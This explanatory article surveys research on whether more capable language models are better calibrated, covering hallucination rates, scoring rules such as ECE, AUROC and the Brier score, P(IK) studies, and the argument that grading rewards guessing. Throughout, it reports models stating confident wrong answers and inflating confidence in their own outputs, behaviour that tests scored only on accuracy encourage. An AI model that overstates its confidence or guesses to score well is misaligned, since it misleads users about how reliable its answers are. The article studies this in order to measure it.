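# Why more capable language models do not automatically know what they do not know

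## Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting it a piece at a time. When a model answers a factual question, the answer comes with some degree of confidence, whether or not the model puts a number on it. Calibration is how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Capability, meaning how often a model answers questions or completes tasks correctly, has grown fast, but researchers disagree about whether calibration improves with it. It might, because a system that has learned more about the world could also have learned more about where its knowledge ends.

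*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), an April report from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a private test of factual recall. No other model had scored as high. But its hallucination rate, the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals, was 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and gave a partial answer or declined to answer on only about 6. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recalled fewer of the facts but had a hallucination rate of 36%. GPT-5.5's overall score was 14 points higher than its predecessor's, and Artificial Analysis attributed most of the gain to knowledge.

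Not every model fits the pattern. By autumn, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. (The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so these figures can't be compared with April's.) *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its GPT-5.6 Sol, about two years newer, on matching anonymous writing samples to their authors. The newer model was both more accurate and better calibrated. Accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, and the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shrank from 60 points to 1. The newer model also sometimes declined the task, which the older one never did. DeepSeek V4, another recent model in the study, combined low accuracy with some of the highest confidence and never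 declined.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a question about which US television station first showed an obscure Canadian reality series. A model may or may not have the station's name stored. It may or may not have an internal signal that tracks whether the name it is about to produce is remembered or invented. If it has the signal, it may or may not act on it by hedging, looking the answer up, or declining to answer (abstention). Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on such questions has come from storing more facts, and little from models getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. A hallucination rate can't settle whether they are right, because it measures only what the model finally does. A rate of 86% is equally consistent with a model that has no signal of its errors and one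 that has an accurate signal but was never trained to use it.

### Reading a model's confidence

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and stressed that the model has to see the options first. In free text, the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so each may get a low probability only because the other exists. To avoid this problem, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured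 the probability of "true".

Token probabilities have become harder to use since then. Many companies don't release them, and written reasoning distorts them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this distortion in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to carry out a comparison they had planned in advance. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it gives the final token "C" a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning that led there was weak.

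A tester can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and measuring the share of answers that agree in meaning. This takes more computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. A second model does not reliably catch the mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports on 15 hard science questions that both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. On wrong answers of this kind, each model also mostly gave the same answer when asked again.

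The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, called verbalised confidence. This works on any model, but the number depends on how and when the question is asked. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two commercial models to estimate their chance of solving a problem before they tried it and again afterwards. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates beforehand were no better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from those it would fail. Its estimates afterwards ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. On logic puzzles, the same model's estimates separated successes from failures somewhat less well afterwards than before. Confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers almost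 no confidence when they were presented as a user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

Abstention is a yes-or-no measure, and it doesn't always indicate doubt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for single words from well-known books, among other things. Most refusals on these questions had to do with copyright. They scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence on a four-option question, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions.

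These readings of a model's confidence can disagree with one another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three formats in five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and an option to pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. If all three measured the same confidence, they should have ranked the questions in much the same order. The strongest correlation between any two formats was 0.25, and the one between the number and the decision to pass was slightly negative. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed on the question when it had the option. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the size of the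 mismatch may not carry over to them. Still, a claim about "the model's confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which format was used to measure it.

### Scoring confidence

Write $p_i$ for the confidence that comes with answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $n$ answers, the overconfidence gap is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i).$$

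Michael and colleagues found that 11 models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. But an average can hide errors in opposite directions. In one of their tests, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence and the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, they averaged 80% confidence and the true chance was 92%. Psychologists have found that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and call this the hard-easy effect.

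Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops such errors from cancelling. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends on the number of bins. One of the signals that Ghosh and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. Some testers square the distances before averaging and take the root at the end, which makes large errors count for more. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 expert-level questions, uses that version. Two of the models on it are each right about 46.5% of the time, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points, so accuracy can't explain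 the difference.

Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, whatever the numbers used. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

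$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving every confidence a model states would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC. When Kale asked GPT-5.4 for its confidence after it had answered, the model was worse calibrated on mathematics than on trivia (an ECE of 0.32 against 0.19), but its confidence sorted right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.61).

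If a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence score, the scores are of little use for sorting its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. Across all the models, 72% of the wrong answers on questions with buried evidence had a stated confidence of 80 or above.

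Discrimination also determines how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. Yona and colleagues surveyed published results and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still around 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. They therefore prefer hedging to abstaining, because a hedged answer still gives readers the correct information when the model has it, while warning them that it may be wrong.

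The Brier score takes in calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Its attraction is that it rewards honesty. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. At a true chance of 70%, reporting 70% costs 0.21 on average and reporting 100% costs 0.30. Scoring by the plain distance between confidence and outcome would have the opposite effect: 70% would cost 0.42 and 100% only 0.30, so exaggeration would pay. A formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score is a proper scoring rule. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the definition to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, whose examples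 also included the logarithmic rule, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under that rule, complete certainty in a wrong answer costs infinitely much.

Like a restaurant rating that mixes food with service, the Brier score doesn't show by itself where a good mark came from. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into its parts in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with confidence $p_k$, $q_k$ the accuracy among them, and $\bar{y}$ the accuracy overall. By the identity above, each group contributes $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$. The second piece, averaged over the groups, equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the group accuracies around the overall one. So

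$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

Forecasters call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The discrimination term is large when a model's confidence levels pick out groups of answers with very different accuracy, and it is subtracted because it improves the score. The base-rate term does not depend on confidence. It hardly matters when comparing weather forecasters, since everyone who forecasts rain for the same town on the same days faces the same base rate. But base rates differ between language models, because the event each model predicts is that its own answer is right.

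### Three models and a hundred questions

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Model A is right on 60 and always states 60% confidence, which makes it a standard example of calibration without discrimination. Model B is right on 90 and always states 99%. Model C is also right on 60, but it states 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 15% on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right.

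| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Discrimination term | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Base-rate term | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.105 |

C's 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,836 of these pairs (54 times 34), the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 15%. In another 528, both answers have the same confidence, so each pair counts as half. C's AUROC is therefore 2,100 out of 2,400, or 0.875.

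ECE ranks A and C joint first, though A's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check and C's is very useful. The Brier score separates A from C, but it ranks B ahead of C, even though B's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all and overstates its accuracy. B scores better because it is right more often, which lowers its base-rate term to 0.09, while C's is 0.24. Because of the same term, a model that guesses blindly among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875, better than A, which gets 60 questions right.

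One correction is to compare each score with its own base-rate term, the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives this as the test of a useful forecast. C passes easily, with 0.105 against 0.24, but B fails, with 0.098 against 0.09. B's readers would do better to replace every 99% with 90%. This would make B perfectly calibrated but would not show which ten answers are wrong. *Calibeating* (2022) shows more generally that relabelling the confidence levels can remove the calibration part of a Brier score, but not the part that remains once every level matches its true frequency.

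This does not make C the better model. If C declines every question on which its confidence is 15%, it answers 60 and gets 6 wrong, while B answers all 100 and gets 10 wrong. Both are right on 90% of the questions they answer, but B gives 36 more right answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Yet by the measure Artificial Analysis uses, B has a hallucination rate of 100% and C one of 13%, because B never declines and C declines most of the questions it would get wrong. Likewise, GPT-5.5's 86% describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer, not how often it lacks one.

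Ghosh and colleagues found a contrast similar to that between A and C when they compared confidence signals on the same 842 questions, where the base-rate term is the same for each signal. Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. But agreement had twice the discrimination term and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Once calibrated, the models' verbalised confidence mostly stayed near their low overall accuracy and rarely rose above 50%, which kept calibration error low but made it a poor way to flag errors.

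### Three views of capability and calibration

One view, which goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, is that self-knowledge grows with scale, meaning the size of a model and the data and computation used to train it. Another is that training and testing reward a confident guess over "I don't know", so a more capable model can get better at guessing without becoming more likely to admit ignorance. The third is that common calibration scores are misleading when the models being compared differ in accuracy, as B and C do.

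Four questions divide them:

- Do more capable models decline more of the questions they cannot answer?
- Do models hold doubts that they do not express?
- Can training improve calibration without a loss of accuracy?
- Do confident errors gather where mistakes cost most?

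## The case that self-knowledge grows with scale

Chatbots start as base models, which have learned only to predict text. The view that self-knowledge grows with scale begins with how developers score those predictions. They apply the logarithmic rule described earlier to each next token to get the log loss. Training adjusts the model in small steps to lower this loss. Because the rule is proper, the model does best by giving true probabilities.

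Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to a continuation that in fact follows a fraction $q$ of the time. Its expected loss, with all other continuations lumped together, and the slope of that loss are

$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is positive when $p$ is too high and negative when it is too low, so training pushes $p$ towards $q$. If the true chance is 60%, a model that gives 70% has an expected loss of 0.696, and one that gives 60% has 0.673. The difference is small, but it recurs in every such case.

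Calibration alone would not need a large model. Model A in the earlier example gave every answer 60% confidence and was perfectly calibrated. Scale matters because log loss also rewards a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Model A's average log loss would be 0.673 and Model C's only 0.364, though both are right on 60 questions out of 100. A larger model can pick up more of the cues that separate a fact it has stored from one it is guessing at. In its strongest form, the view is that self-knowledge is part of predicting well and should improve for the same reasons that prediction does, so developers don't have to add it separately.

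### From tokens to answers

The argument applies to single tokens in text that resembles the training data. That is enough for lettered multiple-choice questions, but in free text, log loss doesn't account for meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) worked out when calibration should still carry over to meanings. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share in the largest group.

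Suppose a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its replies to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, with only partial proof, that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. Whether this one is easy depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers rarer it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has written any answer. It can do so only if it can predict from the question alone how its replies would divide among different answers, though it does not need to identify the right one.

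This account predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that written reasoning can break the calibration, because a model can't predict the result of working it hasn't done yet. Post-training (the later stage that turns a base model into a chatbot) can break it too, if it uses a goal other than log loss. More than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely supported these predictions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned through school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Among three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained on example replies with log loss were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences.

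These results support the log-loss argument but not the claim about scale. Base models with under a billion parameters were already well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models answering directly. If small models' confidence already matches their accuracy, scale can do little to improve calibration. It could still improve discrimination, which calibration error doesn't capture.

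Long passages are harder to calibrate. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models' uncertainty as they write with their log loss on human text. The two should be equal, but uncertainty rose as the models wrote. A model learns from human text but has to continue its own, and one odd token can disrupt everything after it. Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on encyclopedia articles and stories. At the rate that Cao and colleagues give as an illustration, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. They attribute this slow improvement to rare items. If the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing something the model saw only once in $m$ training examples shrinks roughly as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1,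 so the chance hardly shrinks. For code, it is about 1.5, and calibration improved moderately with model size. These results don't measure whether answers are right, but they are a reason not to extend the argument from short answers to long ones.

The argument is weakest for verbalised confidence. Log loss trains a base model to write "90%" where a person would have written "90%", which does not tie the number to how often the model itself is right. The argument also does not apply to questions that are unlike the training text or on which that text is misleading. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

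### The founding study

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this view on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection on which earlier work had found that calibration improves with model size. When the answer options were lettered, ECE fell as models grew in almost every case, and it fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, as long as the prompt listed the answer options.

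Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, and even the largest model was biased against choosing the new option. Twenty solved examples did not fix this. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge each one on its own and reject them all, which is closer to recognizing that it lacks the answer. Kadavath and colleagues also found that accuracy and calibration both improved with size but had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-bench tasks.

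Next they had the models judge their own free-text answers using P(True), their name for the probability of "true" described earlier. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and guessing a missing word. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With them, it was reasonably calibrated, and calibration mostly improved with model size. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the larger models were judging their own answers, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that, as models grew, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

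P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before it answers. To train it, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The 52-billion-parameter model learned this well for trivia but only partly carried it over to other tasks:

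| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (never trained on) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

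Always estimating 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so on missing words the trivia-trained estimates were less accurate than a constant guess, and they were uniformly too low. But on the unfamiliar tasks, larger models were better at separating questions they could answer from those they couldn't, and P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. That estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

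A model could produce numbers like these by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without any information about its own knowledge. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on questions that only one of them got right. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. So each model had some information about its own knowledge, but the model that was right scored only about six points higher on average.

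### Size and self-knowledge since 2022

Later studies often find that larger models get better calibration scores. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score in every family they compared. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Accuracy alone doesn't explain Pro's score, because it was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. But Flash-Lite did worse than the previous generation, even though it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

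*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. In the study, 19 models judged which of 198 portraits were real photographs. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. For the five added four weeks later, all new releases, average confidence was within six points of accuracy. The new models' confidence also better distinguished their correct answers from their errors. Most June models had nearly the same average confidence when right as when wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident when right and Claude Fable 5 was 9.3 points more confident. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, had the largest difference, at 12.4 points, so size is probably not the explanation. The study also covers only one task, with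 two possible answers.

Other studies find that self-knowledge does not improve with accuracy as models grow. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) revisited self-evaluation in openly available models and found the larger ones more accurate but no better at ranking their answers by reliability. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size only because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed.

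In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked newer models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, a question close to P(IK). They switched off written reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task first. Every model was overconfident. In the GPT and Llama families, more capable models were no better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Anthropic's Claude models improved with capability in both overconfidence and AUROC, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several of the non-Claude models.

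*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 leading models on six benchmarks and found that their confidence mostly followed a shared estimate of question difficulty, with a different threshold for each model. This signal is useful because models make more errors on hard questions, but it misses the gaps peculiar to one model, which users are least likely to guess. The study found a model-specific signal only in comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because the reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked how confident they were.

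### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning may matter more than size. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, asking each model to place its confidence in one of ten bands. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Higher accuracy does not fully explain this, because on one set of factual questions the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

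To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the models at intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, while the non-reasoning models' showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then edited one model's reasoning on trivia questions. Cutting the detours and second thoughts raised its ECE from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered its AUROC, while cutting its discussion of its own confidence made little difference. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of this kind of reasoning. The advantage of reasoning grew with model size. This gives the scale view a mechanism that the log-loss argument lacks, in which a model can detect its own uncertainty by attempting the question and finding that another answer also fits.

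Hedging phrases seem to contribute less than the search for alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues removed words such as "maybe" from the model's reasoning, it became more overconfident but its AUROC rose. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think at length makes them express uncertainty more often. However, these expressions are often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers.

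Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning harmed calibration, measured by agreement among repeated answers, in base models that had been well calibrated without reasoning. The effect also depends on which signal is measured. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images, reasoning usually made the probability of the final answer a worse guide to accuracy but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons.

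More reasoning does not always help. Yoon and colleagues got no reliable gain from forcing models to think for longer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Results for numerical estimates are mixed. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that extra effort generally improved the ranges models gave for their forecasts, though hardly at all for GPT-5.1. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so between 9% and 44% of the time, and extra effort did not significantly improve them.

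Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, Kale found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 before it attempted them to 0.472 afterwards. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern on longer tasks, where models repaired real software and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others. Finding an alternative answer may lower a model's confidence on a trivia question, but on a long task its confidence can rise simply because it has done more work.

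### What newer models should show

A shrinking overconfidence gap would be weak support for the view. Michael and colleagues note that confidence that responds only loosely to difficulty will produce overconfidence on hard questions. A more capable model finds the same questions easier, so its gap can close with no gain in self-knowledge. Better discrimination would be stronger evidence. If the view is right, AUROC on the same questions should rise from one generation to the next, including on kinds of task that no one trained the models to judge. When two models know different things, each one's confidence should favor the questions it can answer by much more than the six points that Kadavath and colleagues found. And when newer models are allowed to decline questions, they should decline a growing share of those they would otherwise get wrong, without declining more of those they would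 get right.

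## The case that training rewards confident guessing

A base model can be well calibrated and still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model inevitably invents some facts because it learns to predict text, and that models continue to do so because the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

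### Why a calibrated base model invents facts

A model can learn a person's birthday only from training data that includes it, because no general rule predicts the date. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while other people's appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much such a collection leaves out. If you remove one birthday statement from the training data at random, the rest of the data still gives that person's birthday unless the removed statement was the only mention. So if 20% of the statements are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A base model that imitates this text faithfully will state birthdays for such people equally often, and it will have to guess the dates.

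Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a lower bound:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\geq\;\text{share of facts seen only once}\;-\;\text{miscalibration}\;-\;\text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. This assumes that probability is spread fairly evenly over unseen statements. Without that assumption, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the error term grows with the data until the bound guarantees nothing. The bound holds even if the training data contains no errors. A model could avoid the bound by never stating a birthday, but then its text would no longer resemble what people write, and training on log loss would discourage this.

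The bound covers only arbitrary facts that appear rarely. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and the titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so a model has no statistical reason to get either wrong. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that they may come from a network's limited capacity.

The 2025 paper generalizes the result by comparing writing with a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from errors. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements, as frequent as they are in the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training, by labelling a statement valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is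 it valid") be the share of items it labels wrongly, and $\text{err}$ the share of errors in the text it writes. Then

$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

When the model labels an error valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes the error at least that often. The same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, which explains the factor of 2. Valid statements that the model labels as errors each have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. They may be much more common than that in real text. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability as real text does, so errors must make up the difference. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from calibration at this one threshold. Log loss keeps $\delta$ small because a simple adjustment would otherwise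 lower the loss.

When a birthday is missing from the training data, no method can label dates as right or wrong better than chance. The misclassification rate is then about one half, and nearly every date the model writes for such a birthday is wrong. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is only about 2/364, because each person has two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every birthday it has seen. For the others, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text, and picks a random date the rest of the time. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which don't indicate what the model doesn't know.

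Better models do avoid some other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A more capable model should therefore make fewer mistakes where there is a pattern to learn, but it can still learn a one-off fact only if that fact appears in its training data.

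This is consistent with the evidence that base models are calibrated. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one about 0.3%, which is its true chance of being right, and it still writes a date. In these theorems, "calibration" has the special meaning that the model's output matches the frequencies of real text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and its confidence could match its accuracy, but it is badly calibrated as an imitation of human writing. The theorems therefore apply to base models and leave open whether later training can produce a chatbot that declines to answer when it should.

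### Grading and guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. So to make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, a tester should set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$:

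$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t.$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. Giving $t$ points for declining and none for an error has the same effect.

The grading rule determines whether Model C from the earlier example scores higher by guessing or by declining when in doubt. The model is right on 54 of its 60 confident answers and 6 of its 40 doubtful ones. Under ordinary grading, it scores 60 if it answers everything and 54 if it declines the doubtful 40, so acting on its accurate doubts lowers its score by 6 points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 20 if it answers everything and 48 if it declines the doubtful questions. With a penalty of 3, the scores are −60 and 36.

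Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can take it into account. A test with one confidence threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Repeating the questions with different thresholds would give a closer estimate without asking the model to state a number.

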